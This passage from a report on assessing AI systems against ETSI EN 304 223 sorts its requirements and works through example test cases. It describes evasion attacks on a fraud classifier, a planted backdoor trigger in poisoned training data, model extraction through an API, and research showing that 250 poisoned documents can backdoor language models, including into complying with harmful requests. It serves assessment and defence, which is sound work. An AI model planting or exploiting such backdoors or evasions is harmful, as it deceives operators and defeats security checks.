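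- The guide's quotations don't always match the standard. In the guide, 5.2.2-2 requires "appropriate controls" on an API, while the standard requires "controls that mitigate attacks". The guide also quotes 5.2.5-1 without its limit to releases to System Operators or End-users. A company should copy the provisions into its scope document from EN 304 223 itself.

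## Turning a requirement into a check with a pass or fail result

EN 304 223 lists what companies have to do, but not how an assessor should check compliance. For that, ETSI refers readers to TS 104 216, a specification on conformance assessment. The introduction to EN 304 223 describes TS 104 216 in the present tense, as guidance on how to evaluate AI systems, although ETSI had not finished it. In January 2026, techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* described it as still in development. The committee's web page, ETSI's *TC SAI*, shows four documents, including the platform specification from May 2026, but not TS 104 216. This is weak evidence about its status, because the committee has published many more than four documents. A company planning an assessment should first search ETSI's free catalogue for TS 104 216.

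Publishing TS 104 216 would not make its method compulsory, because EN 304 223 lists the document only as an informative reference, but a contract could still require the method.

*Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (ETSI TS 104 008, 2026) sets out a more general method. In its January announcement, ETSI (2026) argued that audits at a single point in time are no longer enough for systems that change through updates and retraining, and offered automated, ongoing assessment instead. The method covers quality, safety, transparency and governance as well as security. It comes from a different committee, and ETSI's summary of that committee's AI work does not mention EN 304 223. The chatbot company could benefit from a nightly automated check that logging still works. But someone first has to turn each requirement into something a program can measure, which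 is hard for a word like "proportionate".

Without TS 104 216, the company and its assessor have to agree on their own method. They can borrow much of it from ETSI's work on consumer devices.

### The precedent in consumer devices

EN 303 645 sets baseline security requirements for consumer devices that connect to the internet, such as cameras, smart speakers and door locks. Its history resembles that of the AI standard. It grew out of a British code of practice from 2018, and ETSI published it as a European Standard in June 2020. The assessment specification, TS 103 701, followed in August 2021.

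An assessment under TS 103 701 starts with two documents from the supplier. In the implementation conformance statement, the supplier declares which provisions the device meets and which do not apply. In the "implementation extra information for testing", the supplier describes how the device meets each provision it is declared to meet, in enough detail for a laboratory to plan its tests.

The laboratory then runs two kinds of test case. In a conceptual test case, it checks whether the design, as the supplier describes it, would satisfy the provision. In a functional test case, it checks whether the real device works as described. For example, a camera may have to meet the rule that a device's password must be unique to that device or chosen by the user. In the conceptual test, the laboratory reads how the factory generates passwords and decides whether every camera would get a different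 one. In the functional test, it sets up a camera, tries to log in and looks for ways to gain access that the supplier did not mention.

Each part can catch faults that the other misses. A laboratory with two cameras can't tell from their passwords whether the ten-thousandth camera will repeat one of them, but it may be able to tell from the description of how the factory sets passwords. Testing the cameras may uncover a forgotten maintenance login that accepts "admin", which the description would not include.

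All of this works for AI. The chatbot company can base its declaration on the list of applicable provisions it made when setting the scope. Four rows might look like this:

| Provision | Force | Company's declaration | Information for the assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2.2-4, vulnerability disclosure policy | Requirement | Met | Address of the policy, log of reports received |
| 5.2.2-2, controls on the API | Requirement with a condition | Met | API documentation, list of limits, two test accounts |
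| 5.2.4-1.2, hashes | Requirement with a condition | Not applicable | Statement that nobody receives a copy of the model |
| 5.4.2-2, analysis of logs | Recommendation | Not met | Reason for not following it |

Assessors commonly waste time looking for evidence that the company never claimed to have, and the declaration prevents this. It also commits the company to what it declared. If the assessor finds that a partner has a copy of the model, the third row is false and the hashes become compulsory.

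Other parts of the method need changes. A laboratory can buy a camera in a shop and test the same product customers get, but the chatbot runs on the company's own servers. The company could change it overnight or give the assessor a different version from the one customers use. So the assessor should record the model version, a hash of its weights and the text of the system prompt at the start and end of testing, and run some of the tests through the bank's public website.

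Functional tests of an AI model need many trials and an agreed failure rate, because a chatbot may refuse a malicious request on the first attempt and comply on the tenth. EN 304 223 specifies neither the number of trials nor the failure rate. For the software around the model, such as its logs and access controls, a single trial is mostly enough, just as a camera that rejects a wrong password once will normally reject it every time.

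A camera also has one manufacturer who is responsible for most of the provisions. For the chatbot, the publisher of the base model, the chatbot company and the bank each hold part of the evidence, so the declaration needs a column showing who holds each item.

EN 303 645 is often more specific than EN 304 223. Both require a public vulnerability disclosure policy, but EN 303 645 requires the policy to include contact details and timelines for acknowledging reports and giving updates on them. EN 304 223 requires only that the policy be "clear and accessible", so an assessor of AI systems has to write more of the criteria.

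### Sorting the 49 requirements

The table below sorts the 49 provisions that contain "shall" into three classes. A provision is a *record* if the assessor can inspect a document or other written evidence, a *control* if the assessor can test a technical measure, and a *judgement* if the result depends mainly on a question for which the text gives no criterion. The sorting is this report's interpretation, not ETSI's. Where a provision contains duties of different classes, the table gives the class of the main one.

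| Provision | What the assessor examines | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1.1-1 | AI content in the security training, and dates of its revisions | Record |
| 5.1.1-1.1 | Differences between the courses for different jobs | Record |
| 5.1.1-2 | Staff rules and notices about AI threats | Record |
| 5.1.1-2.2 | Programmers' training in secure AI development | Record |
| 5.1.2-1 | Assessment behind the decision to create the system | Record |
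| 5.1.2-1.1 | Minutes of discussions with the Data Custodian | Record |
| 5.1.2-2 | Whether the system can "withstand" attacks, unexpected inputs and failure | Judgement |
| 5.1.2-3 | Audit trail for models, datasets and prompts | Record |
| 5.1.2-4 | Risk assessment of external components | Record |
| 5.1.2-5 | Whether the use is "appropriate" to the sensitivity of the data | Judgement |
| 5.1.2-6 | The system's permissions on other systems | Control |
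| 5.1.2-7 | Due diligence on external providers | Record |
| 5.1.3-1 | Threat analysis and list of managed risks | Record |
| 5.1.3-1.1 | Dates of threat analyses, compared with changes to settings | Record |
| 5.1.3-1.2 | Which functions are "superfluous", and how far to reduce their risks | Judgement |
| 5.1.3-1.3 | Whether controls fit the costs and the company's risk tolerance | Judgement |
| 5.1.3-2 | Notices about threats that the Developer can't resolve | Record |
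| 5.1.4-3 | Technical measures that support human oversight | Control |
| 5.2.1-1 | Inventory of assets and their connections | Record |
| 5.2.1-2 | Tools for tracking, authenticating and securing assets | Control |
| 5.2.1-3 | Disaster recovery plan | Record |
| 5.2.1-4 | Barriers to unauthorised access to sensitive data | Control |
| 5.2.1-4.1 | Checks and cleaning of data and inputs | Control |
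| 5.2.1-4.2 | Whether protection of confidential data and weights is "proportionate" | Judgement |
| 5.2.2-1 | Whether the measures for access control are "appropriate" | Judgement |
| 5.2.2-2 | Controls against attacks through an API | Control |
| 5.2.2-3 | Separation of development environments | Control |
| 5.2.2-4 | Vulnerability disclosure policy | Record |
| 5.2.2-5 | Incident and recovery plans, and results of their tests | Record |
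| 5.2.3-1 | Whether the supply chain processes count as "secure" | Judgement |
| 5.2.3-2 | Written reasons for using a poorly documented or secured component | Record |
| 5.2.3-2.1 | Risk assessment of that component and list of controls | Record |
| 5.2.3-2.2 | Copy of those reasons as shared with End-users | Record |
| 5.2.3-3 | Results of evaluations re-run on released models | Record |
| 5.2.3-4 | Notices to End-users, dated before each model update | Record |
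| 5.2.4-1 | Audit trail of the design and maintenance plans | Record |
| 5.2.4-1.2 | Hashes of released model components | Control |
| 5.2.4-2 | Origin and use of public training data | Record |
| 5.2.5-1 | Security test reports for everything released | Record |
| 5.2.5-2 | Test reports dated before deployment | Record |
| 5.3.1-1 | Notice to End-users about their data | Record |
| 5.3.1-2 | Guidance for End-users | Record |
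| 5.3.1-2.1 | Limitations and possible failures described in that guidance | Record |
| 5.3.1-2.2 | Notices about security updates | Record |
| 5.4.1-1 | Whether a security update was "possible" | Judgement |
| 5.4.1-1.1 | Contingency plans for systems that can't be updated | Record |
| 5.4.2-1 | Logging of system and user actions | Control |
| 5.5.1-1 | Evidence of secure disposal after a transfer | Record |
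| 5.5.1-2 | Evidence of secure deletion after decommissioning | Record |

This gives 32 records, 9 controls and 8 judgements. The boundaries are open to argument. Ten of the 32 records involve the words "regularly", "thorough", "comprehensive", "clear" or "accessible", none of which ETSI defines. I count them as records because an assessor can usually settle much of the question by inspection. For example, one running server missing from the inventory proves that the inventory is not comprehensive. A stricter reader could count all ten as judgements, which would give 22 records, 9 controls and 18 judgements.

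The controls are often quick to test. For 5.4.2-1, the assessor asks the chatbot an unusual question at a known time and looks for it in the logs. For 5.2.2-3, the assessor tries to reach the development environment with an account from the live system, then searches the live system for the bank's support conversations. For 5.1.2-6, if the chatbot only needs to read balances, the assessor uses the chatbot's credentials on a test copy of the account system and tries to change a customer's address. If the change succeeds, the chatbot has a permission it doesn't need.

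Provision 5.1.3-1.3 is one of the hardest to fail. It requires System Operators to apply controls based partly on cost and "corporate risk tolerance", so a company with a high tolerance could justify doing very little. At most, the assessor can check whether the company wrote down its tolerance before choosing the controls, and whether it applied the same tolerance to comparable risks elsewhere.

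"Where possible" in 5.4.1-1 causes a similar problem. A Developer might be able to fix a weakness only by retraining the model for several months. That is technically possible, but the Developer may reasonably disagree that it counts as possible. The assessor can ask for the list of known weaknesses and read the reasons given for those without an update. The assessor has better grounds for a fail result when nobody recorded a reason than when the assessor would have decided differently.

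Hall wrote in *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI*, a blog post from the UK government department behind the code, that the standard turns security principles into "clear, testable requirements". That is fair for 41 of the 49 requirements if reading a document counts as a test, but only nine mainly involve trying something out.

That matters to anyone who buys an assessment. DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026), based partly on a survey of 50 AI security providers, found that the dominant service is penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a system. This is useful for checking the controls and 5.1.2-2, but it can't show whether the company trained its programmers or consulted the Data Custodian. The survey also found good coverage of all 13 principles, but respondents had seen only brief summaries of them, so it does not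 show that they could check each requirement.

### Four worked test cases

The test cases below apply the device method to one provision of each class, plus a second control. They are examples, not ETSI's procedures. Each can end in a pass, a fail or, if the assessor did not get enough evidence to decide, an inconclusive result. Recording inconclusive results separately stops a company from counting missing evidence as a pass, and an assessor from treating a delayed document as a security fault.

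#### Vulnerability disclosure policy (5.2.2-4)

A vulnerability disclosure policy sets out how outsiders can report a security weakness and what will happen next. Developers and System Operators have to "implement and publish" one, so the assessor needs evidence that the chatbot company has done both. The company supplies the policy's web address, the internal procedure for handling reports and a log of the past year's reports.

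1. Start at the company's home page without logging in, and look for the policy.
2. Read it as an outsider would. Check that it gives a way to report a weakness and that it covers the chatbot as well as the company's ordinary software. Someone who gets the chatbot to reveal another customer's conversation should be able to tell whether to report it.
3. Choose five reports from the log, or all of them if there are fewer. Compare what the company did with what the policy promises.
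4. If the log is empty, send a harmless test report through the public channel. Agree on this with a manager beforehand, but don't warn the people who read the reports.

The company passes if anyone can find and read the policy, the reporting channel works and the company handled the sampled reports as promised. It fails if there is no policy, readers need an account to see it, messages bounce or reports went unanswered. If the company withholds its log and the assessor can't send a test report, the result is inconclusive, because publishing a policy doesn't prove that the company has implemented it.

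A policy without timelines would fail under the consumer device standard. EN 304 223 doesn't require timelines, so the assessor can recommend them but can't fail the company for leaving them out.

#### Cryptographic hashes (5.2.4-1.2)

The chatbot company does not distribute its model, so this test applies to the firm that published the base model. That firm supplies a list of every file it has released, the published hashes and the name of the hash algorithm.

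1. Download the model as an ordinary user would, and compare the files with the list.
2. Compute the hash of each file and compare it with the published one. With the common algorithm SHA-256, each hash is a string of 64 characters, and any change to a file almost certainly produces a different string.
3. Find out who could change the published hashes, and whether the same person could also change the files.
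4. Repeat the comparison for one older version that people can still download.

A firm that releases a model as 30 files of weights and four smaller files with settings and vocabulary fails the check if it has published hashes only for the weights. ETSI does not define "model components", but the model will not work properly without the smaller files, and an attacker who alters them can change how it behaves.

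The third step matters because the hashes should let recipients verify that a component is authentic. A hash next to the download link reveals accidental damage but gives much less protection against an intruder who controls the web page, because the intruder can replace both the file and the hash. The firm could sign the hashes with a key it keeps elsewhere, or publish them on a separate site.

The firm passes if every released file has a matching hash and recipients can get the hashes without relying on the download server alone. It fails if a hash is missing or does not match. If all the hashes match but are available only from the download server, assessors may disagree about the result. The firm has released hashes, as the sentence requires, but they don't achieve their stated purpose against the most obvious attacker. The firm and the assessor should settle this before the test.

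#### Controls on the API (5.2.2-2)

A Developer who offers an API to outside customers has to apply controls that "mitigate attacks" made through the API. ETSI's example is a limit on how fast users can query the model, which would slow down attempts to copy or poison it. Because the rate limit is only an example, a Developer can pass without one if it has other suitable controls.

Mitigating an attack only means reducing it, so a limit of a million questions a minute might literally count as mitigation. The company and the assessor therefore have to agree in advance how much harder the controls should make each attack.

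Suppose the bank's customers send 300 questions a minute at busy times, all through the bank's single API key, and the chatbot company limits that key to 400. This protects the server from overload, but an attacker who asks 100 questions a minute through the chat window stays within the limit even at busy times, and could collect 100,000 answers in less than 17 hours to train a copy. If the company allowed each customer 50 questions a day, an attacker with 100 accounts would need 20 days. To apply that limit, the company would need the bank to identify which questions come from the same customer.

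The company supplies its API documentation, a list of attacks possible through the API, the control for each attack, and two test accounts. The parties agree that copying the model with 100,000 questions from 100 accounts should take at least 14 days.

1. Compare the company's list with its threat analysis. Every attack that can come through the API should have a control.
2. Send a question without valid credentials. The server should refuse it.
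3. Send 51 questions from one test account in a day. The server should answer 50 and refuse the last.
4. Log out, log in again and change the network address. The count should not start again at zero.
5. On a test copy, submit hundreds of identical ratings from one account, and check whether they would all enter the next training set.
6. Calculate how long the agreed attack would take with the limits that the tests confirmed.

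The company passes if every listed attack has a control, all the controls work and the calculated attack time is at least 14 days. It fails if any of these conditions isn't met. If the assessor can test only a copy of the system and can't confirm that its settings match the live one, the result is inconclusive.

A chatbot that passes may still be vulnerable to some attacks through the API. Vassilev and colleagues reported that some evasion attacks need fewer than a thousand queries, so twenty accounts could send enough questions in one day. The company needs a different control for these attacks, and the first step should reveal whether it has one.

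#### "Proportionate" protection (5.2.1-4.2)

Developers have to put "proportionate protections" in place where training data or model weights "could be confidential". A test needs a criterion for what counts as proportionate, and ETSI gives none. The assessor can use one that the company or its customer already applies to similar information.

The bank's rule is to encrypt customer records and allow only named staff who need them to read them. The support conversations contain the same kind of information, so the parties agree to apply that rule to them too. They agree on this before the assessor sees how the chatbot company stores the data, because otherwise the company could choose a rule that matches its current practice.

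The company supplies a list of its training data and models, the sensitivity of each, its protections and the reasons for any exceptions.

1. For each item, decide whether it could be confidential. The words "could be" set a low threshold.
2. Compare the protections that the company describes with the agreed rule.
3. Try to open the files with the account of an employee who is not on the list of named staff.
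4. Search for other copies, for example in backups, on laptops or with the labelling contractor, and repeat the third step there.

| Item | Could it be confidential? | What the assessor finds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded base model | No, anyone can download it | – | Not applicable |
| Support conversations | Yes, they contain customers' details | Encrypted, but all 80 engineers can read them | Fail |
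| Weights of the company's own model | Yes, they may reveal training data | Encrypted, and only six named staff can read them | Pass |

The company fails the whole provision because one confidential item has less protection than the rule requires. It would pass if it limited access to the conversations or had recorded a good reason for the exception before the assessment.

The result depends on the yardstick. If the bank's rule were lax, the company could pass with poor protection, and the provision's wording would give the assessor no grounds to object. The assessment report should therefore state the yardstick with the result, as in "fails when measured against the bank's rule for customer records". Another assessor can then dispute the yardstick without repeating the tests. The same approach works for "appropriate" in 5.1.2-5 and 5.2.2-1.

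### Paperwork and traceability

About two thirds of the requirements call for records, so one objection is that the standard rewards paperwork. A company can buy templates, or have a language model write a plausible threat analysis in minutes. It might then pass 32 provisions without making its chatbot any safer. Companies may also move money from things that are hard to check, such as resistance to attacks, to things that are easy to check. A score such as "47 out of 49" would make this worse, because it would count a staff training course as much as resistance to attacks.

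One argument for record-keeping is that some attacks come to light only long after training, and the company then needs to find out what happened. ETSI makes this argument in provision 5.2.4-2, which requires developers to document where public training data came from and how they used it, because they will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all.

Suppose a researcher announces in June that vandals planted false banking advice on a public forum from 3 to 9 February. A company that recorded the address and time of every page it collected can check within minutes whether it took pages from that forum that week. If it did, it can remove them and retrain. If it had recorded only "public web forums, first quarter", it couldn't tell whether the attack affected its model.

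But the second company may well have met the requirement, because the address of the page and the date and time are in 5.2.4-2.1, which is only a recommendation. The reply is right about good records, but the text allows poor ones to pass. A customer who wants to be able to trace a poisoning attack has to put 5.2.4-2.1 into the contract.

Assessors can also make it harder to pass with documents written the week before. They can choose an event, such as the release of a retrained model in March, and ask for the threat analysis, test report and notice to users from that time. The company's version control history can help show when each file was created. Assessors should also start from the running system and check that the records match it. If the system's history contains 40 changes to the system prompt and the audit trail lists only 31, the company has not kept the trail that 5.1.2-3 requires,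 however well written its procedure is.

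## Assessing resistance to poisoning and evasion: a worked example

Six provisions in EN 304 223 relate directly to whether an attacker can fool or corrupt a model. All six can be assessed using one scenario from ETSI's implementation guide, in which a mid-size software company chooses an open-access classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories), trains it on additional datasets and hosts it to detect fraudulent payments.

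ETSI left methods for verifying conformity out of the guide, so the tests below are only examples. All figures are invented except those from published research.

Suppose the company serves 200 online retailers. Its model gives each payment a fraud score between 0 and 1, and the system blocks any payment that scores above 0.8. The company trained the downloaded classifier on two million past payments, 50,000 from a public dataset and the rest from the retailers. It retrains the model every month using the retailers' reports of which payments turned out to be fraud. The company is both a Developer and a System Operator because it adapts the model and hosts the system.

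### Withstanding attacks (5.1.2-2)

Under 5.1.2-2, the company has to ensure that its system is "designed and implemented to withstand" adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and system failure.

The threat model and the list of controls are the evidence for the design. In the guide, ETSI suggests that companies document each control and link it to a test case. The assessor can then trace evasion from the threat model to a control and then to a test. This shows that the company planned for evasion, but not that the control works.

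The assessor draws 300 fraudulent payments at random from those the system blocked in the past year. The sample excludes frauds the system already misses, because they get through without an attack. The assessor then alters each payment and submits it to a copy of the system.

Tests on images usually limit how far each pixel can change. Tests on payments should instead allow only the changes that fraudsters could make and still get the goods. In this example, the assessor may lower the amount by up to 20%, move the payment by up to a day and choose another shop of the same kind, but must keep the same stolen card and delivery country.

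| Attack | What the attacker sees | Frauds that got through | Estimated success rate | 95% limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random set of changes per payment | Nothing | 0 of 300 | 0% | At most about 1% |
| Up to 500 trial versions per payment, keeping changes that lower the score | The fraud score | 45 of 300 | 15% | About 11% to 19% |

Zero successes do not prove that the success rate is zero. The upper limit is the rate p at which 300 failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

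(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

For 45 successes, the usual approximation gives

0.15 ± 1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 / 300) ≈ 0.15 ± 0.04, or about 11% to 19%

These limits allow for chance in which payments were chosen, but not for a better attacker. The 1% limit is correct for random changes, but the system let through 15% of the same payments when the assessor used the scores to guide the changes. A company that had commissioned only the random test could have truthfully reported that fewer than about 1% of altered frauds would succeed.

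Several other details affect what the numbers mean:

- **Related payments.** The calculation treats the 300 payments as independent. If they came from 30 gangs with ten similar payments each, and each gang's payments succeeded or failed together, the sample would really contain 30 cases. Zero successes in 30 gives an upper limit of about 9.5%.
- **Repeated attempts.** A fraudster can try again with another card. At a success rate of 15%, ten independent attempts give a chance of 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%, that at least one gets through.
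- **False alarms.** A system that blocked every payment would resist evasion perfectly. The assessor therefore also records how many genuine payments the system blocks, in this case 2%.
- **Weak spots.** Suppose 100 of the 300 frauds used a shop where the cardholder had bought before, and 30 of the 45 successes were among them. The success rate would be 30% for familiar shops and 7.5% for the others. ETSI gives a similar finding as an example in the guide, where the system rejects fewer evasion attacks if the customer has already used the vendor legitimately.

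The attacker's access also matters. Someone with a retailer's account can see the scores, but a fraudster at an online checkout sees only whether the payment went through. The company could make the guided attack harder by showing retailers broad risk levels instead of exact scores, which ETSI also suggests for this scenario. The assessor would then have to repeat the test, because an attacker might still learn enough from the risk levels.

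EN 304 223 sets no limit on an attack's success rate, so neither result alone decides whether the company meets 5.1.2-2. The parties need to agree on a limit before the test. They might choose 5% because the retailers have budgeted for losses at that level. They also need to agree on the attacker, or the company could meet the limit by choosing the random attack.

With a 5% limit and the guided attack, 45 successes would be a fail, because even the lower end of the interval, 11%, is above the limit. Twelve successes would be inconclusive, because the estimate would be 4% but the interval would run from about 2% to 6%. The assessor would need to test more payments to decide. Without an agreed limit, the assessor could still fail a company that had no controls against evasion, but could only report the 15% success rate and not treat it as a fail.

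The provision also covers unexpected inputs and system failure, which are easier to test. The assessor can submit payments with a negative amount, an unknown currency or no date, and check that the system rejects them or sends them to a person. The assessor can then switch off the model on the test copy and check whether payments go through without a score. If they do, an attacker could overload the model and commit fraud while it is down.

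### Checking the data (5.2.1-4.1)

Provision 5.2.1-4.1 requires Developers, Data Custodians and System Operators to apply "checks and sanitisation" to data and inputs, and to repeat this when they revise a model in response to user feedback. The fraud company revises its model every month using the retailers' reports, so it needs evidence of the checks for every month. It can supply the checking program, the log of rejected records and the date of each run.

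Each party's duty to check data depends on its access to that data. The company can check the retailers' payments, but not the data someone else used to train the downloaded classifier. An assessor therefore can't fail the company for leaving that training data unchecked.

A log shows that the checks ran, but not whether they catch an attack. To test this, the assessor can plant false records in a copy of one month's data:

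1. Plant 250 records with obvious faults, such as future dates and duplicate payments.
2. Plant 250 records that look like ordinary frauds but carry the label "genuine". All of them are purchases of gift cards for an amount ending in 37 cents, which is the trigger for a backdoor. Submit them through a single retailer's account.
3. Run the company's checks and count what they remove.
4. Retrain a copy of the model on the remaining data.
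5. Test it on 200 new frauds that contain the trigger and that the previous model blocked.

Suppose the checks remove 246 of the faulty records but only 20 of the mislabelled ones. The retrained model then lets through 180 of the 200 frauds. For comparison, the assessor also retrains the model without the planted records, and that version lets through three.

The company has met 5.2.1-4.1, because it applied checks and ETSI doesn't specify how much they have to catch. But the result is strong evidence against the company under 5.1.2-2, because the system did not withstand this poisoning attack. This finding may be the more serious of the two for the company, since anyone who knows the trigger can use it repeatedly.

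ETSI's report on data supply chains, TR 104 048, offers some further controls. The controls discussed here come from the 2021 edition, GR SAI 002, but the abstract of TR 104 048 describes nearly the same scope.

One control is to remove outliers, meaning records that differ a lot from trusted data. ETSI argues that poisoned records must lie outside the typical range to have much effect. Removing outliers suits the records with future dates, but each mislabelled payment looks like thousands of others. Only the combination of trigger and label is unusual. ETSI also warns that attackers can get past an outlier filter by gradually shifting what it accepts.

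Checking the data by source, as described earlier, would probably work better here. If the retailer's account normally reports 1,000 payments a month, 230 cheap gift cards with the same last two digits should stand out. An attacker with 23 accounts could submit ten from each, which would be much harder to notice.

Checks on individual records can't detect every attack. ETSI mentions research in which attackers degraded a model by changing only the order of its training data, so every record was still correct.

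The company also has to protect its test data. Developers often hold back part of the training data for testing, and ETSI considers securing this part as important as securing the rest. If the company held back a tenth of its poisoned data, the test set would contain about 23 of the mislabelled payments. A model with the backdoor would classify them as genuine, matching their false labels, so the test would count these errors as correct answers. The assessor should therefore test the model on frauds that someone has confirmed independently.

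### How few poisoned documents are enough

The 230 records make up about 0.01% of the two million in the data. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute (a government body), the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, tested whether such a small share matters. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), they trained 72 language models from scratch with different numbers of poisoned documents.

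The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The researchers trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so larger models received more text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, which made eight combinations of model size and amount of data. They trained each combination separately with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, three times each with different random starting points.

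Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers tested this on 300 prompts by comparing the perplexity of the model's output, which measures how unpredictable the text is, with and without the trigger. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

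The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. With 250 documents, it succeeded at every model size and raised perplexity by more than 200, but with 100 it failed. When each model was trained on the standard amount of text for its size, the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

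Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained existing models further, which is closer to what the fraud company does. They trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000. The model still refused harmful requests without the trigger, and its scores on standard tests barely changed.

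The number 250 is not a safety threshold for the fraud company, because all the experiments used language models, which learn differently from a payment classifier, and tested only simple behaviours. The researchers did not test whether backdoors planted in the first stage of training survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. Their largest model is also small by current standards.

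The study gives the assessor good reason to distrust checks based on percentages. Suppose the company raises an alarm only if more than 0.1% of its records look suspicious. An attacker could plant 250 records in a set of two million and stay far below the threshold of 2,000.

Spot checks have the same weakness. If a reviewer reads 1,000 of the two million records at random, the chance of seeing at least one of 250 poisoned records is about 12%. With 20 million records, it falls to about 1%. The reviewer would also have to recognise the record as poisoned. A company should therefore state the number of planted records its defences can withstand, rather than the percentage. The voting methods described earlier make this possible.

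### Re-running evaluations on the downloaded model (5.2.3-3)

The company must re-run evaluations on any released model it intends to use, so the assessor asks for the company's results on the downloaded classifier and compares them with the publisher's. If the publisher reports that the classifier catches 91% of frauds in a public test set and the company measures 90.8%, the model performs roughly as advertised on that kind of data.

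It gives little information about backdoors. Suppose the classifier has a trigger that occurs by chance in one payment in 100,000. A test set of 20,000 payments has only about an 18% chance of containing the trigger. Even if it appeared once and caused an error, the company would see one mistake among many. In ETSI's own example for the fraud scenario, a new law against money laundering widens the definition of a suspicious payment, and the company re-runs its evaluations to see whether the model still fits. That is a useful check for drift, but it would not expose a hidden trigger.

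A matching hash doesn't help with this either, because it only shows that nobody has changed the file since the publisher hashed it. If an attacker planted a backdoor by poisoning the training data in January and the publisher hashed the finished model in March, the hash is of the backdoored model, and every download will match it.

The publisher could also hash and sign the earlier stages. ETSI lists what this would have to cover:

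- the raw data and the exact steps used to prepare it
- the model's architecture, training algorithm and settings
- the random seeds and the initial and final parameter values
- the results of training and testing.

To verify all of this, someone would essentially have to repeat the whole training process. ETSI says checking only some of the steps saves work but would probably let a strong attacker bypass the protection. Even repeating all the training correctly would reproduce the backdoor if the raw data was already poisoned when the publisher signed it.

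The fraud company can search for backdoors with the detection methods described earlier, although attackers can adapt to those too. It can also train the model further on data it trusts, which ETSI recommends where possible.

The evidence that further training removes backdoors is mixed. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, then continued training on clean text. The backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned data into the training. An assessor therefore can't assume that the company's own training removed any backdoor from the downloaded classifier.

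### Recording public training data (5.2.4-2)

Because the company trained its model on the public dataset of 50,000 payments, 5.2.4-2 requires it to document how it obtained the data, where the data came from and how the model uses it. With a record of the web address, the download date and every model version trained on the data, the company can trace the affected versions if the dataset's maintainers later report tampering, as in the earlier example of the vandalised forum.

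Until someone reports tampering, however, the record for poisoned data looks the same as the record for clean data. It shows how the data reached the company, but not whether the labels are true. Attackers can tamper with well-known sources too. Souly and colleagues cite earlier research estimating that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia. An assessor who finds complete records should therefore write that the company can trace reported poisoning, not that its data is free of poisoning.

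The provision also leaves out most of the company's data, because the 1.95 million payments from retailers are not public. Yet the monthly reports give an attacker the easier way to poison the data. The audit trail under 5.1.2-3 has to cover datasets in general, so the assessor can check it for the retailers' data. In May guidance on data security, the Australian Signals Directorate (2025), a cyber security and signals intelligence agency, recommended tracking provenance and using digital signatures without limiting either to public data.

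For a company with this much data, ETSI suggests hash trees, which combine the hashes of individual records in pairs, then combine the results in pairs until one hash remains. The company signs only that hash instead of signing every record. To check one payment among two million, the assessor needs only about 21 other hashes. This makes it practical to show that nobody has rewritten the records since the company signed the hash, though it has the same limitation as any other hash.

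### Testing before release and deployment (5.2.5-1 and 5.2.5-2)

Provision 5.2.5-1 requires that everything Developers release has been tested as part of a security assessment. The evidence is a test report for each released version. If the hash in the report matches the hash of the model in use, the Developer tested the right model. If the Developer tested a model on 4 May, retrained it on 6 May and released the new version on 8 May, the hashes will differ and the test does not cover the release.

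The provision requires a test but not a good result. A company that reports that 45 of 300 altered frauds got through has met 5.2.5-1, because it tested the model before releasing it. The poor result belongs under 5.1.2-2.

ETSI also doesn't specify which attacks to test. For the fraud scenario, it suggests tests for evasion and for ordinary weaknesses in the application, its interfaces and the platform. The guide lists poisoning as an attack that the system's design should address, but doesn't include it in these release tests. A company that followed the example closely could therefore release a model every month without ever testing for a backdoor.

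Provision 5.2.5-2 requires System Operators to test the system before deployment, with support from Developers. This should reveal things the Developer's test doesn't, because the operator decides how to use the model. Suppose the operations team raises the blocking threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 after retailers complain about false alarms. When the assessor repeats the guided attack, the system is easier to evade, although the model hasn't changed. Now 72 of the 300 frauds get through, or 24%, with a 95% interval of about 19% to 29%.

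The assessor should therefore look for a test that used the live settings and is dated before deployment. The test should cover the whole route from the retailer's website to the decision to block a payment, including any review by staff, because staff might catch some of the altered frauds that the model misses.

The fraud company is both Developer and System Operator. ETSI doesn't require different people to carry out the two tests, and only recommends using independent testers. One report could satisfy both provisions if it covers the released model in its live configuration and the company completes it before deployment, but the company would then lose the benefit of a second check.

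### Writing the finding

The assessor now has to state the result for 5.1.2-2. The shortest option is "The system conforms" or "The system does not conform". A more useful finding might read:

> The system does not meet provision 5.1.2-2 because simulated attackers got more than 5% of otherwise blocked frauds through, the limit agreed before testing. The assessor tested version 16 of the model from 11 to 15 May 2026, on a copy of the live system with a blocking threshold of 0.8, which blocked 2% of genuine payments. For evasion, the simulated attacker had a retailer's account and could see fraud scores, but did not know the model's design or parameters. The attacker could lower the amount by up to 20%, move the payment by up to a day and choose another shop of the same kind. The assessor drew 300 frauds at random from those blocked in the past year and tried up to 500 versions of each; 45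 of the frauds got through (15%, 95% interval 11% to 19%). With one random set of changes per fraud, none got through (95% upper limit 1%). For poisoning, the simulated attacker submitted 250 mislabelled payments through one retailer's account in one month, of which the company's checks removed 20. After retraining, 180 of 200 previously blocked frauds with the attacker's trigger got through (90%, 95% interval 86% to 94%). After retraining without the planted payments, three got through. The assessor did not test attackers who know the model's parameters, other triggers, slower poisoning over several months, or backdoors already present in the downloaded classifier. The results do not apply to other thresholds or model versions.

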